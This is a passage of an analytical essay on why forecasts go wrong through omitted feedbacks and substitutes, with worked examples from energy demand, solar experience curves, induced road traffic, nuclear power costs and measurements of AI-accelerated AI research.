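Now leave the price alone and let better technology reduce the energy needed for the same output by 2.3 percent a year from 1979 to 2000. The result is the same:

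168 × (1 − 0.023)^21 ≈ 103

In models like Hudson and Jorgenson's, demand responded to price, but the technology behind that response was effectively fixed. The modellers estimated the response from past data, so their forecasts assumed that people would keep reacting to prices as they had before. The models therefore contained only a weak balancing feedback.

Technology may not account for the whole gap, because the economy also grew more slowly than some forecasters expected. Chauncey Starr, for example, assumed that energy use would keep its relation to national output and that output would keep growing at its post-war rate. Both assumptions were wrong. The price match also holds only for 2000. Oil was much more expensive in the early 1980s, and the efficient equipment and designs of those years stayed in use after prices fell. That fits Sanstad's explanation, since a temporary price rise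 can leave permanent savings only if it changes equipment, technology or habits.

Some people did see the potential for savings. In 1976 the energy analyst Amory Lovins published a "soft path" scenario, based on engineering estimates of how much efficiency could improve, that almost exactly matched total energy use in 2000. Lovins wanted to show that a low-energy future was possible. Many of the scenario's details were well off, however. It had renewables supplying 26 percent of energy in 2000 and nuclear power supplying none, while the actual shares were 7 and 22 percent. It also had total energy use falling by the end of the century, when it was rising.

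In a later survey of nearly 200 energy experts, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave the analytical quality of Lovins's study an E, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A−. So at least some forecasters knew about the efficiency response and had decided it would be small.

### British energy scenarios

Thirty years after the embargo, forecasters in Britain still underestimated how far demand could fall. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 80 scenarios from 2002 to 2009. Final energy demand, the energy that reaches users, fell 21 percent, from 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2002 to 116 million in 2022. The only scenario that came close was Red, from the Tyndall Centre, the climate research centre that also carried out the review.

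The "one in 80" figure has several limitations. The scenarios described 2050, so the reviewers drew a straight line from each scenario's starting year to 2050 and read off the value for 2022. For a scenario that falls quickly at first, this gives too high a value for 2022. Some scenarios also lacked usable demand data, and their writers were mostly exploring possible futures rather than predicting one.

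Many of the scenarios projected that demand would fall by 2022, but by too little. By the definitions used here, that is closer to a wrong value than to an omitted variable. Gharde and colleagues say efficiency in homes, industry and services played a key role in the fall, but they also list slow economic growth, the move of some manufacturing abroad, and Covid-19. They don't separate the effects of these causes or test whether high prices caused the efficiency gains. The British case is therefore better evidence that forecasters underestimate falls in demand than that scarcity causes those falls.

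The scenario writers weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Most expected British power stations to be capturing and storing their carbon dioxide at scale by 2022, but none was. Gharde (2025), in *The promise and the proof*, blames models that find the cheapest energy system and credits the Tyndall Centre's "backcasting", which starts from a desired future and works back to the present. I'm not convinced the method explains much, because the centre's other 2005 scenarios also used backcasting and still missed.

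### Electricity for computers

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills made the opposite kind of forecast in *Forbes*, arguing that computers would sharply increase electricity demand. In their article, reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), they estimated that the internet used about 8 percent of US electricity and that all computers and chips used about 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity within a decade.

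The forecasters acknowledged efficiency gains, noting that one new Cisco router carried 16 times as much data as its predecessor on the same power, but argued that demand for computing was growing faster than efficiency. Lovins replied that manufacturers were already making devices more efficient to save money and keep chips from melting. He argued that an electricity bill of over $100 billion a year would push them to do more, creating a balancing feedback on electricity use.

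A more basic problem was the starting figure. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, checked the calculations behind the internet estimate against measurements and industry data. They cut the total from 295 terawatt-hours a year to about an eighth of that. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.)

| Category | Mills's estimate (TWh) | Corrected estimate (TWh) | Main correction |
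|---|---|---|---|
| Large dot-com companies | 72 | 5.5 | About 19 kW per mainframe with cooling, not 250 kW |
| Smaller web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Several websites share a server, and each server draws less power |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Electricity per minute of calls, from a phone company |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | About 200 W per PC with its accessories, not 1,000 W |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | The same, with fewer hours online |

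Careful measurement in 1999 could have prevented these wrong values. *Electricity used by office equipment and network equipment in the U.S.*, a fuller count by Koomey's group, found that office, network and telecommunications equipment used about 3 percent of US electricity, including the electricity for manufacturing it. Huber and Mills expected the digital share to grow nearly fourfold, from 13 to 50 percent. The same growth from 3 percent gives about 12 percent, so the wrong starting value alone accounts for most of the gap between their forecast and a modest one.

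Their growth rate also looks too high, at least for data centres. A presentation from the Environmental Law Institute describes US data-centre demand as nearly flat from 2008 to 2014. Operators ran several jobs on each server, cut the power used by idle servers, and moved work to large, efficient sites. In 2014 data centres used 58 terawatt-hours, roughly 1.5 percent of US electricity. That figure leaves out PCs and networks, but it is far below half of US electricity.

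Demand then rose sharply again, so anyone who had concluded from the flat years that efficiency would keep it level was wrong within a few years. Berkeley Lab (2025) reports that US data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, more than double their 2017 use, largely because of AI servers. It projects 325 to 580 terawatt-hours for 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers*.

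According to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centres worldwide used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, even though the electricity needed per AI task was falling at an unprecedented rate. Enlit, an energy trade outlet, reports that electricity use per task was falling at least tenfold a year, while total use by AI-focused data centres grew 50 percent.

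The two trends are compatible because

electricity use = number of tasks × electricity per task

If electricity per task falls tenfold and people run three times as many tasks, total use falls by 70 percent. If they run 15 times as many, it rises by 50 percent. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres did rise by 50 percent in 2025, but the 15-fold figure is only illustrative, because people also moved to more demanding kinds of task. Cheaper tasks can attract enough new use to raise total consumption, which economists call a rebound effect. Total American energy use also rose after 1973 despite the savings, but at only about a third of the rate that Dupree and West had projected.

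### What a compute shortage does to algorithmic progress

Leaving out efficiency gains causes the opposite error in a compute-based AI forecast. Dupree and West were forecasting energy use itself, so the omission made their number too high. An AI forecast uses computation to predict a date. If a chip shortage pushes developers to get more out of each FLOP, a forecaster who leaves this out will predict too late a date.

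Bio Anchors omits efficiency gains prompted by costly computing, because Cotra sets the pace of algorithmic progress in advance. A user who expects a chip shortage can lower the projected FLOP per dollar, but the compute requirement still falls at the same pace.

In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), a compute shortage slows algorithmic progress rather than speeding it up, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that improve algorithms.

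The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is the compute for training and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. The second describes how A grows:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

E is the compute for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the point where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. That happens when λ × g(E) = β × g(A), so

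g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the result is

g(time horizon) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(compute)

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute with unchanged algorithms. Everything in front of g(compute) is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Suppose compute has been doubling twice a year and slows to one doubling a year. The table compares three ways algorithms could respond.

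| Case | Doublings of compute per year | Doublings of A per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2 | 1.9 | 6.8 months |
| Slowdown, preset algorithmic progress | 1 | 1.9 | 9.1 months |
| Slowdown, progress depends on experiments | 1 | 0.95 | 13.6 months |
| Slowdown, efficiency gains make up the loss | 1 | 2.9 | 6.8 months |

The last row shows the most extreme form of the energy precedent. Algorithms would have to improve about 7.5-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, which would be difficult for researchers with fewer chips.

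Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI succeeds half the time on month-long tasks by 2033, rather than by 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, with some levelling off at the top. This supports their first equation, but it doesn't show that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, an assumption they themselves call contestable.

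The historical trend doesn't show how AI progress would respond to more expensive compute either. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew steadily, and OpenAI's staff grew quickly too. Energy use and GDP also rose together before 1973, but that correlation didn't show what would happen when oil became expensive. With the estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use, adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still lowers time-horizon growth by about 45 percent. The model also excludes a loop in which AI researchers rapidly improve software without more hardware.

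AI might not follow the energy precedent because developing a more efficient training method uses compute, the scarce resource itself, whereas an engineer can design a more efficient car engine without burning much oil. A chip shortage strengthens the incentive to save compute but leaves less of it for the experiments that show how. Whitfill and colleagues model only the second effect. The incentive could lead companies to hire more researchers, choose experiments more carefully, or test ideas on smaller models.

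Companies could also change how they divide compute between training and experiments, which the main version of the model holds constant. In one variant, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of research compute and experiments take the rest. A company could then halve its compute for experiments and make its training run 5.5 times larger. With γ at 0.45, this would roughly double the time horizon, but the company could do it only once, and algorithmic progress would slow afterwards.

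### Evidence from 2025 and 2026, and the verdicts

The fall in electricity per AI task shows that large efficiency gains continued while supplies were tight. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports bottlenecks across the supply chain that make the fastest near-term growth less likely. But the fall in electricity per task is weak evidence that shortages caused the gains, because efficiency might have improved as quickly with plentiful chips. It also covers only the electricity used to run AI systems, whereas Bio Anchors and the slowdown model are based on the compute needed to train them.

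A better test would compare developers who lost access to chips, such as Chinese companies under American export controls, with similar developers who didn't. It would have to show that the restricted companies' own algorithmic progress sped up after the restrictions began, relative to everyone else's. A cheap, capable Chinese model wouldn't be enough, because its developers could have used methods that others discovered with far more compute. Without such a comparison, it remains unclear whether limited access to compute speeds up or slows down algorithmic progress in AI.

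In the Takeoff Speeds model, a shortage would leave less compute for running the AI systems that do some of the research. In the AI Futures Model, it would reduce the number of experiments. GATE comes closest to the energy precedent, because its planner can put more money into research when that pays better than buying chips. But a shortage could lower the return on AI as a whole, and the planner would then invest less in everything.

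| Model | Verdict on algorithmic progress | Effect of a compute shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Fixed | None |
| Takeoff Speeds model | Responsive to research effort | Slows progress once AI does part of the research |
| GATE | Responsive to investment | Could speed progress up or slow it down |
| AI Futures Model | Responsive to research taste and experiments | Slows progress |
| Whitfill and colleagues' model | Responsive to experimental compute | Slows progress in proportion |

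## Growth that feeds on itself in solar power, road traffic and AI research

In a reinforcing feedback loop, a change leads to more of the same change. When solar panels get cheaper, people buy more of them, and manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply as they produce more. Other loops counteract the change, as when high energy prices lead people to save energy. A forecaster who leaves out a reinforcing loop, or fixes one of its variables in advance, will usually underestimate growth.

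### The experience curve

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production, the number ever built, doubled. Economists have since found this pattern, called the experience curve or Wright's law, in many other products:

cost(X) = cost(X0) × (X ÷ X0)^(−w)

X is cumulative production, X0 is its level today, and w measures how strongly cost responds to cumulative production. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−w), is the fraction by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles.

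Suppose w is 0.32, which gives a learning rate of 20 percent, and panels cost $1.00 per watt when manufacturers have made 100 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) of them in total. Panels then cost $0.80 per watt at 200 GW, $0.64 at 400 GW and $0.51 at 800 GW. Each further 20 percent cut takes twice as many new panels as the last, so cost falls steadily over time only if production keeps growing.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested the curve on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They fitted it to a few years of old data, forecast later years, and found errors about as large as their statistical theory predicted. But they gave the model the true figures for later production, so they tested only half of the loop, the step from production to cost.

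Even the effect of production on cost is hard to establish. If cumulative production grows by 40 percent a year, a 20 percent learning rate makes cost fall by about 10 percent a year. A technology that got 10 percent cheaper every year regardless of production would show the same cost decline. Lafond and colleagues point out that causation can also run the other way, because a lower price attracts buyers and so raises production. The difference matters to a government considering subsidies for solar panels, since extra sales lower future costs only if production causes the decline.

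### Closing the loop

The other half of the loop is how buyers respond to price. Suppose manufacturers in the example sell 20 GW a year at $1.00 per watt, and every 20 percent fall in price doubles yearly sales. A doubling of cumulative production then doubles yearly sales too, so sales stay at a fifth of cumulative production, and both grow by 20 percent a year. The table compares this with three models that each leave out part of the loop.

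| Model | Cost per watt after ten years | Yearly sales after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and sales both fixed | $1.00 | 20 GW |
| Cost follows the experience curve, sales fixed | $0.70 | 20 GW |
| Full loop, but cost can't fall below $0.80 | $0.80 | 40 GW |
| Full loop | $0.56 | 124 GW |

The second model includes the experience curve but predicts none of the growth in sales. In the third model, cost reaches the floor in the fourth year and sales stop growing.

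The growth rate stays at 20 percent only because of the numbers chosen. If price cuts attracted fewer buyers, sales would still rise, but by a smaller percentage each year, while growth would speed up if they attracted more. The example also leaves out that buyers eventually run out of roofs and uses for electricity.

### Cost floors and growth limits in energy models

Large energy models often contain both halves of the loop. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compares its forecasts with integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate and are used to find the best way to meet a climate target. Many of these models assume an imaginary planner who knows all future costs. Given an experience curve, this planner would buy a huge number of panels early to make later ones cheap, faster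 than anyone could build them.

Modellers prevent this by limiting how fast solar can grow and setting a floor on its cost. In these models, cost and deployment respond to each other until they reach the limits, and are then fixed. Actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that cost floors exist. They accept that there must be some limit on the speed of deployment, but nobody knows what it is, and setting it too low always leads models to overestimate solar's cost and underestimate its deployment.

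They also looked at 2,905 projections, by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but the actual fall was 15 percent a year. At the average projected rate, cost in 2020 would have been 77 percent of its 2010 level, but it fell to about 20 percent. A forecast published in 2010 and based only on Wright's law came much closer.

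The gap doesn't show how much of the error came from the floors and growth limits, because a learning rate set too low would have the same effect, and that would be a wrong value rather than an omitted variable. The broken floors are better evidence of an omission, because a floor treats a variable that can still change as a constant.

The limit is also hard to estimate from data. Sales of a successful technology usually follow an S-curve, growing fast and then slowing as the market fills up. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard ways of fitting such a curve put the limit too low, sometimes even after the technology has reached 30 percent of it. Using a method meant to avoid this, Wagenvoort forecasts that solar panels will produce about 80 trillion kilowatt-hours a year by 2050, with a 90 percent interval of 13 to 470 trillion. The same method gives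 a lower forecast for wind power than many of the climate scenarios do, so the scenarios don't underestimate every renewable technology.

Forecasters can't add an experience curve to every forecast, because Way and colleagues find that most technologies haven't become much cheaper. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and carbon capture is no cheaper after 50 years of commercial use. Nuclear power has become more expensive, although Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, cite evidence that its costs fell in South Korea. They also warn that for a new technology nobody knows the learning rate, or whether a factory in one country learns from production in another.

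### The International Energy Agency's solar scenarios

The best-known underestimates of solar growth are in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook*. The agency insists that its long-range scenarios are not forecasts. Its central scenario shows what would follow from governments' existing or announced policies. Its net-zero scenario works backward from zero net emissions in 2050 to the changes needed to reach it. The agency also publishes forecasts of renewable energy, but they cover only about the next five years.

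In the 2010 edition's central scenario, the world's solar capacity reached about 180 GW by 2024. The world had about 40 GW at the end of 2010, so this implies average additions of 10 GW a year. Actual capacity passed 180 GW around the start of 2015. In the 2017 edition, projected additions averaged 74 GW a year until 2040, although actual additions exceeded 90 GW in 2017.

The 2022 net-zero scenario was far more ambitious. Its annual solar additions peak at 657 GW in 2040, according to researchers at LUT University in Finland writing in pv magazine, who put actual installations in 2024 at 593 GW. The agency itself counted 605 GW for 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

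| Edition and scenario | Projected additions | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, central | About 10 GW a year on average to 2024 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| 2017, central | 74 GW a year on average to 2040 | Over 90 GW in 2017, 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2022, net zero | Peak of 657 GW a year in 2040 | 593 GW in 2024, 605 GW in 2025 |

A scenario projects what happens if certain policies hold, and many governments strengthened their policies after 2010. Some of the gap between the scenarios and actual solar growth must therefore come from policy. But cheap panels make it easier for a government to adopt an ambitious solar target, so policy is partly a result of the growth it speeds up.

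The LUT researchers reviewed every edition from 1993 to 2022 and found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, while those for solar were far too low. They think the scenarios leave out cheap ways to use solar power when the sun isn't shining, such as batteries in homes and cars, though their support for a fully renewable energy system may bias this explanation. If they are right, the missing variable is on the demand side of the loop.

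### New roads and new trips

Transport models often use a fixed trip table, which lists how many trips people make between each pair of places. If a planner adds a road to such a model, the same trips spread over more road and journeys get faster. In reality, some people respond to faster journeys by driving more often or moving further from work. This extra driving is called induced traffic, and a model with a fixed trip table leaves it out.

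Measuring how much traffic new roads create is difficult because governments build roads where they expect traffic to grow. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner studied American metropolitan areas from 1983 to 2003. To avoid this problem, they used differences in road space traceable to a 1947 highway plan, nineteenth-century railways and early exploration routes. All three influenced where the highways went, but none could have been a response to traffic in the 1980s.

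They found that 10 percent more interstate highway led to about 10 percent more driving on it. With a fixed trip table, traffic per lane would have fallen by 9 percent, but in their data it hardly changed. The extra traffic came mainly from residents driving more, an increase in commercial driving and people moving to the area. Relatively little came from other roads.

Unlike falling solar costs, induced traffic tends to limit itself, because congestion returns and discourages further trips. It feeds on itself only if officials respond to the congestion by building more road. A forecaster who omits induced traffic will predict too little traffic and too much time saved. The road may still be worth building, since the people making the new trips benefit from them.

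### The research loop in AI

AI systems can do some of the research that makes the next AI systems better. To write this as an equation, let A be software quality, the same multiplier that converts physical compute into effective compute, and let R be research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × R^l

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The exponent l measures how much additional effort helps. If l is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and if l is 0.5, it gives only 41 percent more. The exponent b measures how quickly progress gets harder, as in the Takeoff Speeds model. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

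g(A) = R^l ÷ A^b

Now suppose that AI does the research, so that R grows in proportion to A. With units chosen so that R equals A, the equation becomes

g(A) = A^(l − b)

Growth accelerates if l is greater than b, because each improvement speeds up research more than using up easy ideas slows it down. If l is smaller than b, growth slows. If they are equal, A grows by a constant percentage, much as sales did in the solar example.

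Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If l is 0.5 greater than b, the next two doublings take 8.5 and 6 months. If l is 0.5 smaller, they take 17 and 24 months. In the accelerating case, the equation gives infinite software quality after about 41 months, which is impossible. Something the equation leaves out, perhaps a shortage of computation for experiments, would have to stop the acceleration.

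Nobody knows for certain whether the ratio for AI research is above or below 1. Whitfill and colleagues use a ratio of this kind for OpenAI, 0.95, though their research input is experimental compute. That value is so close to 1 that a small error in either exponent would reverse the result.

R also doesn't have to grow in proportion to A. While people do most of the research, better AI may add little to the total. As AI takes over the tasks that had limited the rest, R can rise faster than A for a while. Progress would speed up during this transition even if l is smaller than b, and slow down again afterwards.

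Bio Anchors leaves out AI's contribution to research. If an AI did half of all AI research in 2030, the paper's forecast for 2031 would stay the same.

The three later models all include some version of the loop. With Davidson's best guesses, it more than halves the time from 20 to 100 percent automation. In GATE, the loop works mainly through the money that automation brings in.

Including the loop brings the forecast dates forward by an amount that depends on l, b and how soon AI starts to raise R. In 2020, when Cotra published Bio Anchors, AI did too little research for anyone to measure its effect on R. By late 2026, companies and outside evaluators were trying to measure it.

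### Measurements of AI-accelerated research

The largest outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the AI model Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

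Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

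Faster improvement doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. People could have invented these models without help from AI.

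Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The index covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models already do so well on many of its tests that they have little room to improve.

If METR's figure is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

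The calculation starts with effective compute, which grows through both software and training compute. If software used to supply half the growth, and training compute grows no faster, software has to improve three times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

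Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and the computation they use for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. After some months at the higher speed, researchers have also used up more of the easy ideas, which raises Cotra's estimate to around ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, although people are not very good at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

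The amount of code gives a lower bound on the gain in researchers' output that relies less on impressions. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

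None of this establishes that l is greater than b, because METR measured a change in speed during the handover, when progress could accelerate whether or not it is. Distinguishing the two cases would require checking whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does most of the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against a quick slowdown.

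In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led, so any bias they share with Claude could affect the estimate.

The share of the work Claude does also differs from the speed-up it provides. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, the whole would take 74 percent as long, so the work would get done 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up requires Claude to also help people with the other 74 percent, which it no doubt does.

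OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

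Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the rise since March reflects their choices as well as better agents. The agents have improved by more than the figures show if researchers now hand over more ambitious tasks, and by less if researchers have learned which tasks to avoid. OpenAI warned in an earlier report on research acceleration, published in September, that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures like these, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

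### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. Its new milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it couldn't have both. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

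They estimate from METR's findings that AI alone produces a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is about the same as crediting AI with 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9. They then project the date in several ways.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
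| Extend the trend in how much research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are close together but not independent, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves. One error could therefore move several dates at once. The last method is also sensitive to when the acceleration began. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because such runs usually have slower growth.

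Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4 percent. The model already let AI's contribution to research respond to AI progress, so a lack of that feedback can't explain the surprise. Some of its parameters may have been wrong, or it may have left out something else. Lifland and colleagues considered both kinds of correction but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

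## Scarce inputs and the substitutes found for them

AI systems that speed up AI research still need chips, electricity and data. If one of these runs short, progress slows unless researchers find a substitute. Some forecasters have predicted too much growth because they left out an input that turned out to be scarce or expensive. Others have predicted too little because they included a scarce input but left out its substitutes.

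### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 (Gielecki and Hewlett, *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, 1994). Actual capacity in 2000 was 97.9 gigawatts (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *Nuclear Power Plant Operations, 1957-2010*).

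Official forecasts fell over the following years, but not by enough. A report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives the Atomic Energy Commission's 1974 forecast and a 1975 update by the agency that took over the commission's research. In 1979 Congress's auditor, the GAO, included a scenario in which the Three Mile Island reactor accident did not significantly affect nuclear growth.

| Forecast | Capacity in 2000 | Multiple of the actual figure |
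|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | 825 to 1,500 GW | 8 to 15 |
| AEC, 1974, lowest case | 850 GW | 8.7 |
| Update of the lowest case, 1975 | 625 GW | 6.4 |
| GAO scenario, 1979 | 340 GW | 3.5 |

The 1974 forecast was already far off by 1985, when its lowest case had 230 gigawatts and the country had 79.

Part of the error came from electricity demand, which grew 8.3 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 but only 2.9 percent a year from 1974 to 1993. Between 1973 and 2000, the higher rate would have multiplied demand by 8.6 and the lower rate by 2.2. If the AEC expected the old growth to continue, slower demand growth accounts for a factor of about four, and the 1972 forecast would still have been two to four times too high without it.

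Construction costs are the most likely explanation for the rest. Gielecki and Hewlett report that plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost $623 per kilowatt, in 1982 dollars and without interest, while those begun in 1976 and 1977 cost $2,132. Utilities raised their estimates as they gained experience, but not fast enough. For plants begun in 1974 and 1975, they expected to pay $615 per kilowatt and paid $2,346. Even when plants were 90 percent complete, the estimates were about 14 percent below the final estimate.

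These costs rose as more plants were built, the reverse of the usual experience curve. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that the cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time total American capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of four standard reactor designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

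For one common plant design, 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, on-site supervision and temporary buildings. Engineers kept changing designs to meet new safety rules, and crews had to redo finished work. The AEC's forecast therefore depended on the skilled labour needed to design, build and check a plant while the requirements were changing, which the AEC had taken for granted.

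Nuclear construction costs may not have risen everywhere. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* reports stable or falling costs in Japan, India and South Korea. In *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) reject a study with similar conclusions, arguing that its analytical choices hide the real cost of construction. Eash-Gates and colleagues say that independently verified figures for Japan and South Korea are largely missing.

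The Breakthrough Institute also finds that the cost of American plants fell for more than a decade before it rose. If so, early forecasters who expected cheap plants read the record correctly, and their mistake was leaving out a variable rather than getting a value wrong. This excuse is weaker for forecasts from the mid-1970s, because costs were rising by then.

The scarcity that most worried the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was of uranium. In the letter introducing *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), the AEC argued that only breeder reactors, which can use nearly all of the uranium instead of less than 1 percent, would secure the energy supply of future generations. It also admitted that it had not tried to assess how research might make other energy sources cheaper. Utilities built reactors that together needed far less uranium than the AEC had planned for, and they could meet demand with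 coal and gas when nuclear plants became too expensive.

### Coal, minerals and oil

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain's growth could not last because it depended on coal. Consumption was growing by about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,600 million in 1961, and miners would have to dig deeper and more expensive pits. According to Craig and colleagues, Jevons thought Britain could either burn its coal quickly and flourish briefly, or burn it slowly and decline.

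British coal output peaked in 1913 at under 300 million tons, and the economy kept growing as oil and other technologies replaced coal in many of its uses. Jevons had considered substitutes, including petroleum, which he thought was scarcer than coal. He assumed they would always contribute little, so they still count as an omitted variable.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and her co-authors, used a computer simulation to study how population, industry, food, pollution and resources affect one another. It treated non-renewable resources as a fixed stock whose depletion technology could slow but not reverse.

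An example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a country has 100 years' supply of a mineral at today's rate of use, and use grows by 3 percent a year. The supply then lasts about 47 years. If discoveries and substitutes add 3 percent to the remaining stock each year, it lasts about 100 years. If they add 4 percent, the country always has 100 years' supply left at that year's rate of use.

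Cole and co-authors, whom Craig and colleagues quote, objected that the simulation assumed a fixed amount of economically available resources and diminishing returns from resource technology. They considered neither assumption historically valid. When modellers added innovation and substitution, the simulation no longer tended towards collapse.

Meadows and her co-authors gave a partial answer in the book. In one run they doubled the stock of resources, and in another they assumed that nuclear power and recycling made resources practically unlimited. Pollution ended growth in both. When they added pollution controls, food ran short. The disagreement was about whether technology could relieve every limit in time, and events have not settled it. The book's standard run has growth ending within a century of 1972, so we can't call it a failed forecast like Jevons's.

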